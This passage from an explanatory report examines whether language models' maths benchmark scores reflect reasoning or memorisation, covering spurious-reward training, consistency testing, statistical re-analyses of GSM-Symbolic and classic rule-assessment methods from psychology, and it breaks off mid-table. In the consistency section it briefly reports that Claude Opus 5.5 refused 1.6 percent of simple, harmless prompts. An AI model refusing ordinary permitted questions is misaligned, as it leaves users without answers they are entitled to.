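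Part of the gain may have come from the model learning to handle the chat format rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the standard markers around a chat message greatly lowered the untrained model's score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original study, notes that critics put the untrained model's real accuracy at 64.3 percent, not 49.4. From that starting point, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points instead of 21.4.

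Researchers also disagree about how random rewards could have any effect. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to a limit on how much training can raise a word's probability in one step. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the ceiling would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restrains it. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues think they strengthened a habit of reasoning in computer code, while Wu and colleagues think they strengthened the recall of memorized answers.

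Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this effect is too small to matter. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, not just in the Qwen-Math models that prompted the suspicion of contamination. They argue that a strong model benefits more because it writes fewer wrong solutions that a random reward could reinforce. But most of their evidence comes from MATH-500.

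*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to answer correctly after such training. These questions showed signs of memorisation on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench, where the gain was marginal and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that memory contributed to the gain on the older benchmark and that something else caused the small gain on the newer one.

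The best evidence that contamination is not the full explanation comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2, a model whose developers published many intermediate versions. One version's score rose from 13.5 to 80 percent after training with random rewards, although it could not have seen the problems before. That was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was only 4.5 points. When the training used solutions the version had written itself, the average gain was 13.7 points.

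In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23 percent. The model can't have learned a method from questions that had no content, so the training must have helped it use abilities it already had, perhaps including the ability to answer in the required format.

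*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their models, prompts and training settings. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. Whatever the cause, a higher score on a benchmark older than the model needs confirmation on new problems. The comparison should average results over many training runs, because the best run can be far from typical.

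### Consistency in late 2026

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 current models on 544 simple prompts in 136 families. Each family has one seed prompt and three variants with changed names, order or layout. More than half of the families use images, for example to ask how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model tried every prompt six times without tools.

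With six tries at each prompt, the researchers could separate repetition from variation. If a model is right in $c$ of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

If one of the six answers to a prompt is wrong, the chance that four picked at random are all right falls from 100 to 33 percent. If two are wrong, it falls to 7 percent. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that 16 tries, four at each prompt, are all right. The table shows the averages.

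| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | Four tries at each of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, and on average they got all 16 tries right in 86 percent of families. Repeating each prompt barely lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score, so it nearly always either solves a given prompt every time or fails it every time. Repetition alone lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score by 16 points.

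The last column is lower partly because it requires success on four prompts instead of one. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated what it would be if success on each prompt in a family were independent of success on the others. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculated figure was 77.4 percent and the actual figure was 80.5 percent. Across the 12 best models, the actual figure was only 2 to 8 points higher than the calculated one. A model that lacked the skill for a whole family would tend to fail all four prompts, and the difference would have been much larger.

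When one of these 12 models made any mistake in a family, its mistakes were limited to one of the four prompts 61 to 85 percent of the time. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three prompts together had only 11 wrong answers. The researchers had checked that all four prompts required the same logic, so an edit that preserves the logic can still make a prompt much harder for models.

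The models tried seeds and variants equally often, so their scores on the two can be compared directly, which VAR-MATH does not allow. Among the top 12 models, the share solved in all four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between seeds and variants. A small difference is expected because the researchers wrote the seeds from scratch, so the models had no published answers to remember. The exam therefore shows how far a strict score can fall below a single-try score when the models cannot rely on memory of the originals.

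Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't represent performance on everyday questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the results also reflect visual perception more than mathematical method. On the families about mathematics and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 tries right 98.3 percent of the time. In 8 percent of all wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that made the question different.

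A strict score also magnifies the effect of failures unrelated to reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of its tries, and counting these refusals as correct would raise its score in the last column from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

The results also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people each tried the seed prompts once, and they were right 90.8 percent of the time on the prompts the researchers kept. If their mistakes were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 tries in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. Their consistency is unknown because nobody asked them to repeat a prompt or try the variants.

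## Checking whether harder arithmetic or chance explains a drop

A model may score lower on variants than on the originals because the variants involve harder arithmetic or because it scored well on the originals by chance, rather than because it relies on familiar problems. GSM-Symbolic is a good case for separating these explanations because other researchers have re-analysed its results and repeated most of the experiment.

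### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates and drew 50 instances of each. They arranged the 5,000 instances in 50 sets, each with one instance of every template. They tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier. Of these, 21 were open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI. The table shows six of the 25 models.

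| Model | 100 originals | Average of 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the model's 50 scores on the new sets. Scores also varied between the new sets, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini.

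When only the names changed, the original score was close to the middle of the new scores. Changing the numbers instead lowered the scores and spread them out more, and changing both had the largest effect.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the high scores on the original problems. Their broader explanation, which they also give for the GSM-NoOp results, is that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

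A larger drop in accuracy from changing numbers than from changing names is consistent with the model recalling answers, but a model using a valid method with occasional slips would show the same pattern if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, the model must find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The longest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-9B-it scored 79.1 percent on the standard problems, 68.1 percent with one added clause and 41.8 percent with two, while o1-preview stayed above 92 percent throughout. They take the accelerating drop in accuracy as further evidence against formal reasoning.

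More clauses also mean more calculations and more chances for error. But a constant error rate per calculation can't fully explain Gemma's results, because the first added clause lowered its score by 14 percent and the second lowered it by 39 percent. The second clause must have been harder in some other way, which would also make the problem harder for a model using a valid method.

### How much scores vary by chance

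If a model has a probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ independent questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.85$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. Among 50 such scores, the gap between the highest and the lowest averages about 4.5 standard errors, or 16 points. Chance alone can therefore explain a range of 12 points.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes this argument in detail. It points out that the scores on the 50 sets varied less than they would have if the questions were independent.

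The shared templates explain why. Each set contains the same 100 problems with different names and numbers. A template that a model always solves, or always fails, adds the same amount to every set and so causes no variation. If the model solves a random instance of template $t$ with probability $p_t$, the variance of its score on a set of 100 is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \text{the average of } p_t(1-p_t).$$

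If all templates were equally hard for Gemma2-9B-it, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual standard deviation is 3.0 points, which implies a typical range of about 13 points, close to the range that Mirzadeh and colleagues found surprising.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that an ideal reasoner should show almost no variation. A student who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so each $p_t$ should be close to 0 or 1. They show that Gemma2-9B varies more than this even when only the names change, which rules out larger numbers as the cause. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show whether the model is copying familiar steps or making careless slips, since either would cause variation.

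### Whether the drop is larger than chance

A drop is conventionally called significant if it is at least about two standard errors, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. Whether a drop meets that threshold depends heavily on how the tester treats the shared templates. The table shows the results under three different assumptions for Gemma2-9B-it, which lost 7.9 points.

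| Assumption | Standard error | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| The original score has no sampling error | 0.4 points | 19 standard errors |
| All 5,100 questions are independent | 4.1 points | 1.9 standard errors |
| Each original is like one more instance of its template | 3.0 points | 2.6 standard errors |

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the first assumption and found significant drops for the large majority of the models they checked. Their test counts drops as significant too easily, because the original score comes from only 100 answers and could itself be high by chance. They acknowledge that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

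The ICLR Blogposts critique treats all the questions as independent. Under that assumption, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new instances, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. This test is somewhat too cautious because it ignores the shared templates. The critique acknowledges this limitation, but accounting for the templates would require results for individual questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not published.

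The last assumption fits the design best. It also shows that generating more instances hardly helps. With $T$ templates and $K$ instances of each, the standard error of the drop is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)},$$

where $V$ is the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$. Raising $K$ from 50 to 5,000 would lower Gemma's standard error by less than a tenth of a point, since there is still only one original per template. Using 400 templates instead of 100 would halve it.

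Some of the published scores are also probably copying errors. In five cases, a base model and its instruction-tuned version have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic average and standard deviation. Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-it, for example, both average 25.6 percent, although they scored 50 and 33 percent on the original problems. These duplicated scores produced both the largest drop in the study (Gemma-7B, 24.4 points) and the largest gain (Llama3-8B, 13.6 points). The critique found significant differences for four models, including Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B. Without those two, only Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 remain.

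The critique also reports a test for a general decline, using one model from each of seven families. The decline was just significant when these were the largest models ($p = 0.047$) and just short of significance when they were the smallest ($p = 0.078$). The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

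*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the open-weight models on the same questions, and its scores support the suspicion about copying errors. Its averages on the new instances were within 5 points of the published ones for the five instruction-tuned models with duplicated entries, but differed by 18 to 27 points for four of the five base models. In the rerun, Gemma-7B lost 0.3 points instead of the published 24.4, and Llama3-8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

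With results for every question, Długosz and colleagues could use a *mixed-effects model*. This is a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates how much the change from original to variant matters on top of that:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + u_t + bv.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $a$ is the language model's general level and $u_t$ is an adjustment for template $t$. The variable $v$ is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so $b$ measures the effect of the change. The odds ratio, $e^b$, was 0.23 for Phi-2, so if Phi-2 had an 80 percent chance of solving an original (odds of 4 to 1), its chance on a variant would be about 48 percent (odds of 0.92 to 1).

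To find out how much $b$ could vary by chance, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and estimated $b$ again using all the results from each template drawn. They repeated this 2,000 times for each language model. If nearly every repetition gives a negative $b$, the drop probably doesn't depend on a few unusual templates.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all eight did worse on the variants. But with 20 tests at the 5 percent level, about one would be significant on average even if nothing had changed. Długosz and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest $p$-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, remained significant. The next smallest $p$-value, for Phi-3.5-mini, rose from 0.013 to 0.25.

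The other models may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. With a typical standard error of about 3.5 points, the test would miss a real 5-point drop about 70 percent of the time, even before the correction. A modest general drop is therefore plausible, but these data aren't enough to tell reliably which models have it.

The 20 models all answered the same 100 original problems, so their results are also not independent evidence. If those problems were easier than typical instances of their templates, every model would tend to do worse on the variants, whatever method it used.

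### Larger numbers in the new instances

The original problems do seem to have been easier in at least one way, with smaller numbers. One GSM8K problem describes 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and asks for the number of balls, which is 14. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem.

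In one of its instances, 71 of 238 toys are blocks, 47 are animals, 30 are rings and the rest are balls, so the correct answer is 90 balls. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and concluded that the problem contained an error.

The ICLR Blogposts critique estimates the effect of the larger ranges from how well two models add numbers of different lengths. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points. Both estimates are for a single template and may not hold for the other 99.

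Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they widened the ranges somewhat to get enough instances, but argue that the arithmetic stayed easy. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions and found that 98.9 percent were right on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on GSM-Symbolic. In a problem with four calculations, this difference would raise the chance of at least one error from 4.3 to 6.6 percent. That could explain about 2 points of the model's drop, which was only 3.4 points in total in the re-evaluation.

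Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of problems. The numbers in the variants tended to be larger, and the difference was far too big to be chance. The share of numbers up to a given size was as much as 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

They then measured each problem's *digit load* by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so making one number ten times larger adds 1 to the load. The original toy problem has a load of about 5.1, and the instance with 238 toys has about 7.4. When they added this measure to the statistical model, the change from original to variant no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight language models.

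These results don't show that larger numbers explain those four drops, because a small adjustment can make a barely significant effect lose its significance. The estimated effect $b$ shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini, but for Gemma-2B it shrank by less than a fifth, and its $p$-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081.

The measure is also crude, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores fractions, decimals, numbers written as words, and the type of calculation, so multiplying 47 by 30 has the same digit load as adding 47 to 30.

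### Letting a program do the arithmetic

A more direct test is to have a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem, then ran the function to get the answer. The model still had to work out which calculations to do. They tried a short version of this prompt and one that first lists the given quantities, along with two new prompts in ordinary language. The last column below averages the changes for the seven models other than Phi-2.

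| Prompt | Phi-2, originals | Phi-2, variants | Phi-2, change | Other seven models, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GSM-Symbolic prompt | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | −7.7 |
| Reworded examples | 45.0% | 37.0% | −8.0 | −3.5 |
| Examples that list the quantities | 63.0% | 46.0% | −17.0 | −1.3 |
| Code | 63.0% | 66.6% | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Code that lists the quantities | 66.0% | 63.8% | −2.2 | −1.2 |

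Phi-2 is the only model whose drop remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the drop disappeared when the model wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic. With the short code prompt, its score rose by 27 points on the variants and 3 points on the originals. Phi-2 could evidently plan solutions to the variants about as well as to the originals. If it had been repeating remembered answers to the originals, having to write a function should have lowered its score on them, but that score did not fall.

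Other explanations aren't entirely ruled out. Phi-2 often gave no answer with the original prompt, which may have contributed to the drop. But it rarely did this with the other ordinary-language prompts, and it still lost 17 points with one of them.

The results for the other seven models are less informative. Długosz and colleagues selected these models for their large drops with the original prompt. Chance probably exaggerated some of those drops, so they would tend to shrink with any new prompt. Listing the quantities in ordinary language reduced the average drop about as much as listing them in code, so there is little sign that the computer's arithmetic caused the reduction.

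Długosz and colleagues found only one explanation for the drops in Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, which was that the models had repeated patterns from their training data. Both models had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and with that prompt the size of the numbers had little effect. The explanation was reached by ruling out other causes, and the evidence for it is weak. Neither drop is significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma-2-9B also lost 5.5 points with the reworded examples, compared with 7.9 with the original ones, so rewording didn't clearly eliminate its drop. Długosz and colleagues add that extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format could produce the same results.

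All of these models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and none is recent, so the re-evaluation is weak evidence about today's leading models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication, concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models, although most of its evidence comes from adding irrelevant facts to problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost little accuracy in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, which supports that conclusion.

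### Sorting errors into logic and arithmetic

Testers can also read the working to see what kind of mistake caused a wrong answer, but this is hard to do for thousands of solutions. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program that follows the same steps. If the program gives the right answer, the model's plan was sound and it must have miscalculated or copied a number wrongly. If the program's answer is also wrong, they classify the mistake as a logical error.

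The researchers gave GPT-4o the numbers from the problem but not its text, because it tended to correct faulty reasoning when it also had the question. They checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

Researchers made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and enlarged the numbers in six levels. The new numbers have as many digits as the originals at the lowest level and are between 1 million and 10 million at the highest, except that only one of the numbers in a multiplication is enlarged. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

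| Model | Logical, same digits | Logical, millions | Other, same digits | Other, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Errors in arithmetic and copying increased most, but logical errors also became more common in the smaller models, by up to 14 points, even though each problem still required the same plan. Larger numbers can therefore cause a wrong plan as well as a wrong calculation, so a logical error on a variant is not necessarily due to memorisation.

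Some of the smaller increases may come from errors in the classification. The check of 200 can't rule out that GPT-4o misjudged 4 percent of the wrong solutions, which could account for much of Llama 3.2 3B's 5-point increase. Logical errors can also go unnoticed when the numbers are small. Two random single-digit numbers are equal about one time in nine, so a model that confuses them still gets the right answer that often. With three-digit numbers, this happens about one time in 900. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the 14-point increase.

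Shrestha and colleagues also let four of the models try each problem up to 48 times. Gemma 2 2B produced a sound plan at least once for 92 of 100 problems with the original number of digits and for 94 of 100 with numbers in the millions. The larger numbers made the model less likely to choose a valid method, but it could still find one.

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) reports a similar result with 250 templates and 2,000 variants of each. Half of the variants use numbers from 1 to 99, and the rest use numbers from 1 to 9,999. A language model rewrote each wrong solution with letters in place of the numbers, and a program compared the resulting formula with the correct one. The table gives averages for six open-weight models.

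| Numbers | Right answers | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 68.0% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 36.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Calculation errors grew from 25 to 72 percent of all errors, so most of the extra failures with large numbers were arithmetic errors. Reasoning errors nearly doubled as well, but part of that increase may be misclassified calculation errors, because the rewriting worked only about 90 percent of the time in a preliminary test. If a failed rewrite counts as a reasoning error, this could account for around 5 of the 19.2 points in the last row.

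Yang and colleagues took their templates from the GSM8K training set, which developers may legitimately use to train models. The models' scores on the original problems may therefore reflect familiarity, and the drop on the first set of variants could come from both the loss of that familiarity and harder arithmetic. Comparing the two sets of variants avoids this problem because both are new.

### Controls for a fair comparison

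A tester can separate these causes with a few precautions, most of which require no new problems.

1. **Match the size of the numbers.** Each range should include the original value, and the variants should have about as many digits as the originals in the question, the intermediate results and the answer. Checking only the question isn't enough, because two small numbers can have a large product.
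2. **Pair each variant with its own original.** Pose both with the same prompt and settings, and calculate the difference for each template before averaging. Templates that are always easy or always hard then add no noise to the comparison.
3. **Resample whole templates.** The ten or fifty instances of a template are versions of one problem and must stay together. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did this with ten instances of each of 100 templates, and did not treat its 1,000 questions as independent.
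4. **Spend effort on more templates.** For a model like Gemma2-9B-it, 400 templates would lower the standard error of the drop to about 1.5 points, enough to detect a real drop of 5 points about nine times in ten.
5. **Add a calculator condition.** Pose the originals and the variants both with and without a program to do the arithmetic. A drop that disappears with the program probably came from calculation, while one that remains needs another explanation, such as a wrong plan.
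6. **Correct for the number of models tested, and report the size of each drop with its margin of error.** A loss of 5 points with a margin of 7 is compatible with no drop at all and with a loss of 12 points. Calling it "not significant" hides the second possibility.

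## Inferring the cause from the pattern of answers

If a drop remains after these controls, the wrong answers can help explain it. Starting from the earlier table of predictions, the tester works out what answer each suspected cause would produce on every variant and compares it with the model's answer. As in the square example, answers that repeatedly match the predictions for one cause, such as recall or a shortcut, are evidence for that cause. Errors that match none of the predictions suggest slips or guessing.

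Psychologists developed this approach in the 1970s to study how children solve problems.

### Siegler's balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler used a technique known as rule assessment in his 1976 paper "Three Aspects of Cognitive Development". Children look at a scale with weights at various distances from its centre, and predict which side will go down or whether the scale will balance. Siegler proposed that a child follows one of four rules, which Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Symbolic Model of Cognitive Transition*, also describe:

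- **Rule 1.** The side with more weights goes down.
- **Rule 2.** The side with more weights goes down, but if the weights are equal, the side with the greater distance does.
- **Rule 3.** Weight and distance both count, and the child guesses when they favour different sides.
- **Rule 4.** The child multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, which is the valid method.

Siegler divided the problems into six types. The table gives an example of each, with the percentage of right answers that Schmidt and Ling list for each rule. "3 at 2" means three weights at distance 2.

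| Type | Left side | Right side | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4 at 2 | 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 2 | 3 at 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, more weight wins | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, more distance wins | 3 at 2 | 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
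| Conflict, scale balances | 3 at 2 | 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

On a test with equal numbers of each problem type, Rule 2 and Rule 3 both produce a score of 67 percent. The pattern of answers distinguishes them, because only a child using Rule 3 will miss problems where the side with more weight goes down. That child does worse on these problems than a child using the cruder Rule 1.

The method can identify only rules that the tester has thought of. A child who adds weight and distance, instead of multiplying them, would get all six examples in the table right and appear to use Rule 4. A problem with one weight at distance 5 on the left and three weights at distance 2 on the right would expose the mistake. The sums are 6 and 5, so the child would choose the left side, but the products are 5 and 6, so the right side goes down. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues,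 1989) examined the criticism that rule assessment overlooks other rules that people use.

Children also make occasional mistakes, so the tester has to decide how closely the answers must fit a rule. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) criticises Siegler's cut-off as arbitrary and instead uses a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers and tests how many rules are needed to explain the data.

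### BUGGY and faulty subtraction

A balance-scale problem has only three possible answers, so a child can easily match a rule's prediction by chance. Arithmetic is more informative because a faulty procedure determines the digits of the wrong answer. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a program that represents addition and subtraction as networks of small procedures. Changing one of them produces a *bug*, a systematic error that the program can simulate.

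Their colleague Allan Collins gives an example of a bug in addition, in *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning* (Collins, 1978). A pupil answers five problems as follows:

- 41 + 9 = 50
- 328 + 917 = 1,345
- 989 + 52 = 1,141
- 66 + 887 = 1,053
- 216 + 13 = 229

The first and last answers are right and the others are 100 too high. The pupil carries correctly but never resets the carry to zero. In 328 + 917, the 1 carried from the units correctly goes into the tens but is then added to the hundreds too. Collins suggests that a child might count carries on the fingers and forget to fold them back down. This bug would produce the right answers as well as the wrong ones, since 41 + 9 has no hundreds column and 216 + 13 has no carry.

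Even so, these five answers leave some doubt, because they also fit a pupil who adds an extra 1 to the hundreds, if there are any, whenever the units produce a carry. A four-digit problem such as 1,446 + 2,815 would separate the two explanations. A pupil whose carry never resets would answer 5,361, and a pupil who adds the extra hundred would answer 4,361. The right answer is 4,261.

BUGGY could train teachers to choose such problems. It picked a bug and showed a few examples, and the user posed new problems until they thought they had identified the bug. BUGGY checked this by having the user predict the faulty answers to five test problems.

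Brown and Burton also used BUGGY to analyse a subtraction test that 1,300 pupils in grades four to six had taken. According to Collins, about 40 percent of the pupils used an essentially correct procedure, about 40 percent made systematic errors and about 20 percent made errors in which the program found no pattern. The table shows the three most common bugs applied to three problems.

| Procedure | Pupils | 258 − 113 | 253 − 118 | 103 − 45 |
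|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 145 | 135 | 58 |
| Turns a top 0 into 9 when borrowing, but doesn't borrow from the next column | 107 | 145 | 135 | 158 |
| Always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger | 54 | 145 | 145 | 142 |
| Skips a top 0 when borrowing, and takes 0 − 4 to be 4 | 34 | 145 | 135 | 48 |

All four procedures give the same answer to 258 − 113, so that problem can't show which one was used. The problem 253 − 118 identifies only one of the bugs, but each procedure gives a different answer to 103 − 45.

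In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a bug as the explanation for a pupil's errors only if it could generate the pupil's answers to the whole test. This made them very unlikely to mistake random errors for a bug. They also distinguished bugs from slips, which are unintended actions.

Such a strict standard can leave many people without a diagnosis. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed for about half of the children they analysed. A tester studying a language model should expect some patterns of answers to match no cause on the list.

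### Turning the match into odds

A cause can be right even if it doesn't predict every answer, because slips also occur. Probability provides a way to weigh such imperfect matches. The *likelihood* of an answer under a suspected cause is the chance that the cause would produce that answer. If the answers to five variants are independent, the odds between causes $A$ and $B$ become

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{answers})}{P(B \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(a_1 \mid A)}{P(a_1 \mid B)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(a_5 \mid A)}{P(a_5 \mid B)}.$$

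The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. Each of the others shows how much one answer changes them.

In the earlier cyclist problem, the riders start 45 miles apart and, at 18 and 12 miles per hour, meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. Suppose a model answers correctly, and the tester considers three possible causes: a valid method, recall of the answer 27, and a shortcut that multiplies Alicia's speed by the original 1.5 hours. The last column shows the model's hypothetical answers to five variants.

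| Alicia's and Beth's speeds | Valid method | Shortcut | Recalled answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| 18 and 9 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| 20 and 5 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 32 |
| 18 and 12, with new names | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

Suppose that under any of these causes, the model gives the predicted answer 90 percent of the time. Otherwise it slips and gives one of 20 other plausible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 percent. The likelihoods of all five answers are then:

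| Cause | Calculation, in the order of the variants | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Valid method | 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.9 | 0.0000001 |
| Shortcut | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.9 | 0.0033 |
| Recalled answer | 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.9 | 0.0000001 |

The answers are 32,400 times as likely under the shortcut as under either of the other causes. If the tester initially thought a valid method was 18 times as probable as the shortcut, the shortcut is now 1,800 times as probable as a valid method.

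Only some of the variants contributed to this result. With speeds of 12 and 15, the answer 18 multiplies the odds of the shortcut against the valid method by 0.9/0.005, or 180. Speeds of 18 and 9 multiply these odds by the same factor, but they don't help to separate the shortcut from recall, because both explanations predict 27. Speeds of 10 and 20 separate the shortcut from recall but not from the valid method.

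The variant with new names doesn't change the odds, because all three causes predict 27 and each fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Even a hundred such variants wouldn't change them. The answer of 32 also leaves the odds unchanged. Its variant could have separated all three causes, but none of them predicted 32, so that answer is equally unlikely under each.

Odds of 1,800 to 1 are much too high for a real test, because they depend on the slips being independent. Suppose a model with a valid method misreads a phrase that appears in every variant, and the misreading leads to the same values as the shortcut. After the first matching answer, the second would be almost certain, so it would add almost no evidence. Counting the factor of 180 only once gives odds of 10 to 1.

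The odds also compare only the causes on the list. If the model had answered 40, 12, 33, 8 and 27, all three causes would fit equally badly. This scattered pattern would be several hundred times as likely if the model were guessing evenly among about 20 plausible answers as it would be under any of the three. But a valid method that slipped 80 percent of the time would fit about as well as guessing. Having a program do the arithmetic, as in the re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, could help distinguish that method from guessing.

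### Studies of how models fail

Some recent studies record which kinds of change make a model fail. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels. Six kinds of change kept the numbers and the answer, and the seventh made the question unanswerable. A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. For most kinds of change, the software set the level by measuring how much the text had changed instead of using the level it had requested.

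The August 2026 study tested four older models. It defines a model's *collapse point* as the lowest level at which the model's accuracy falls below 80 percent of its accuracy on the original problems. The table shows the collapse points for the answer-preserving changes that made at least one model collapse.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
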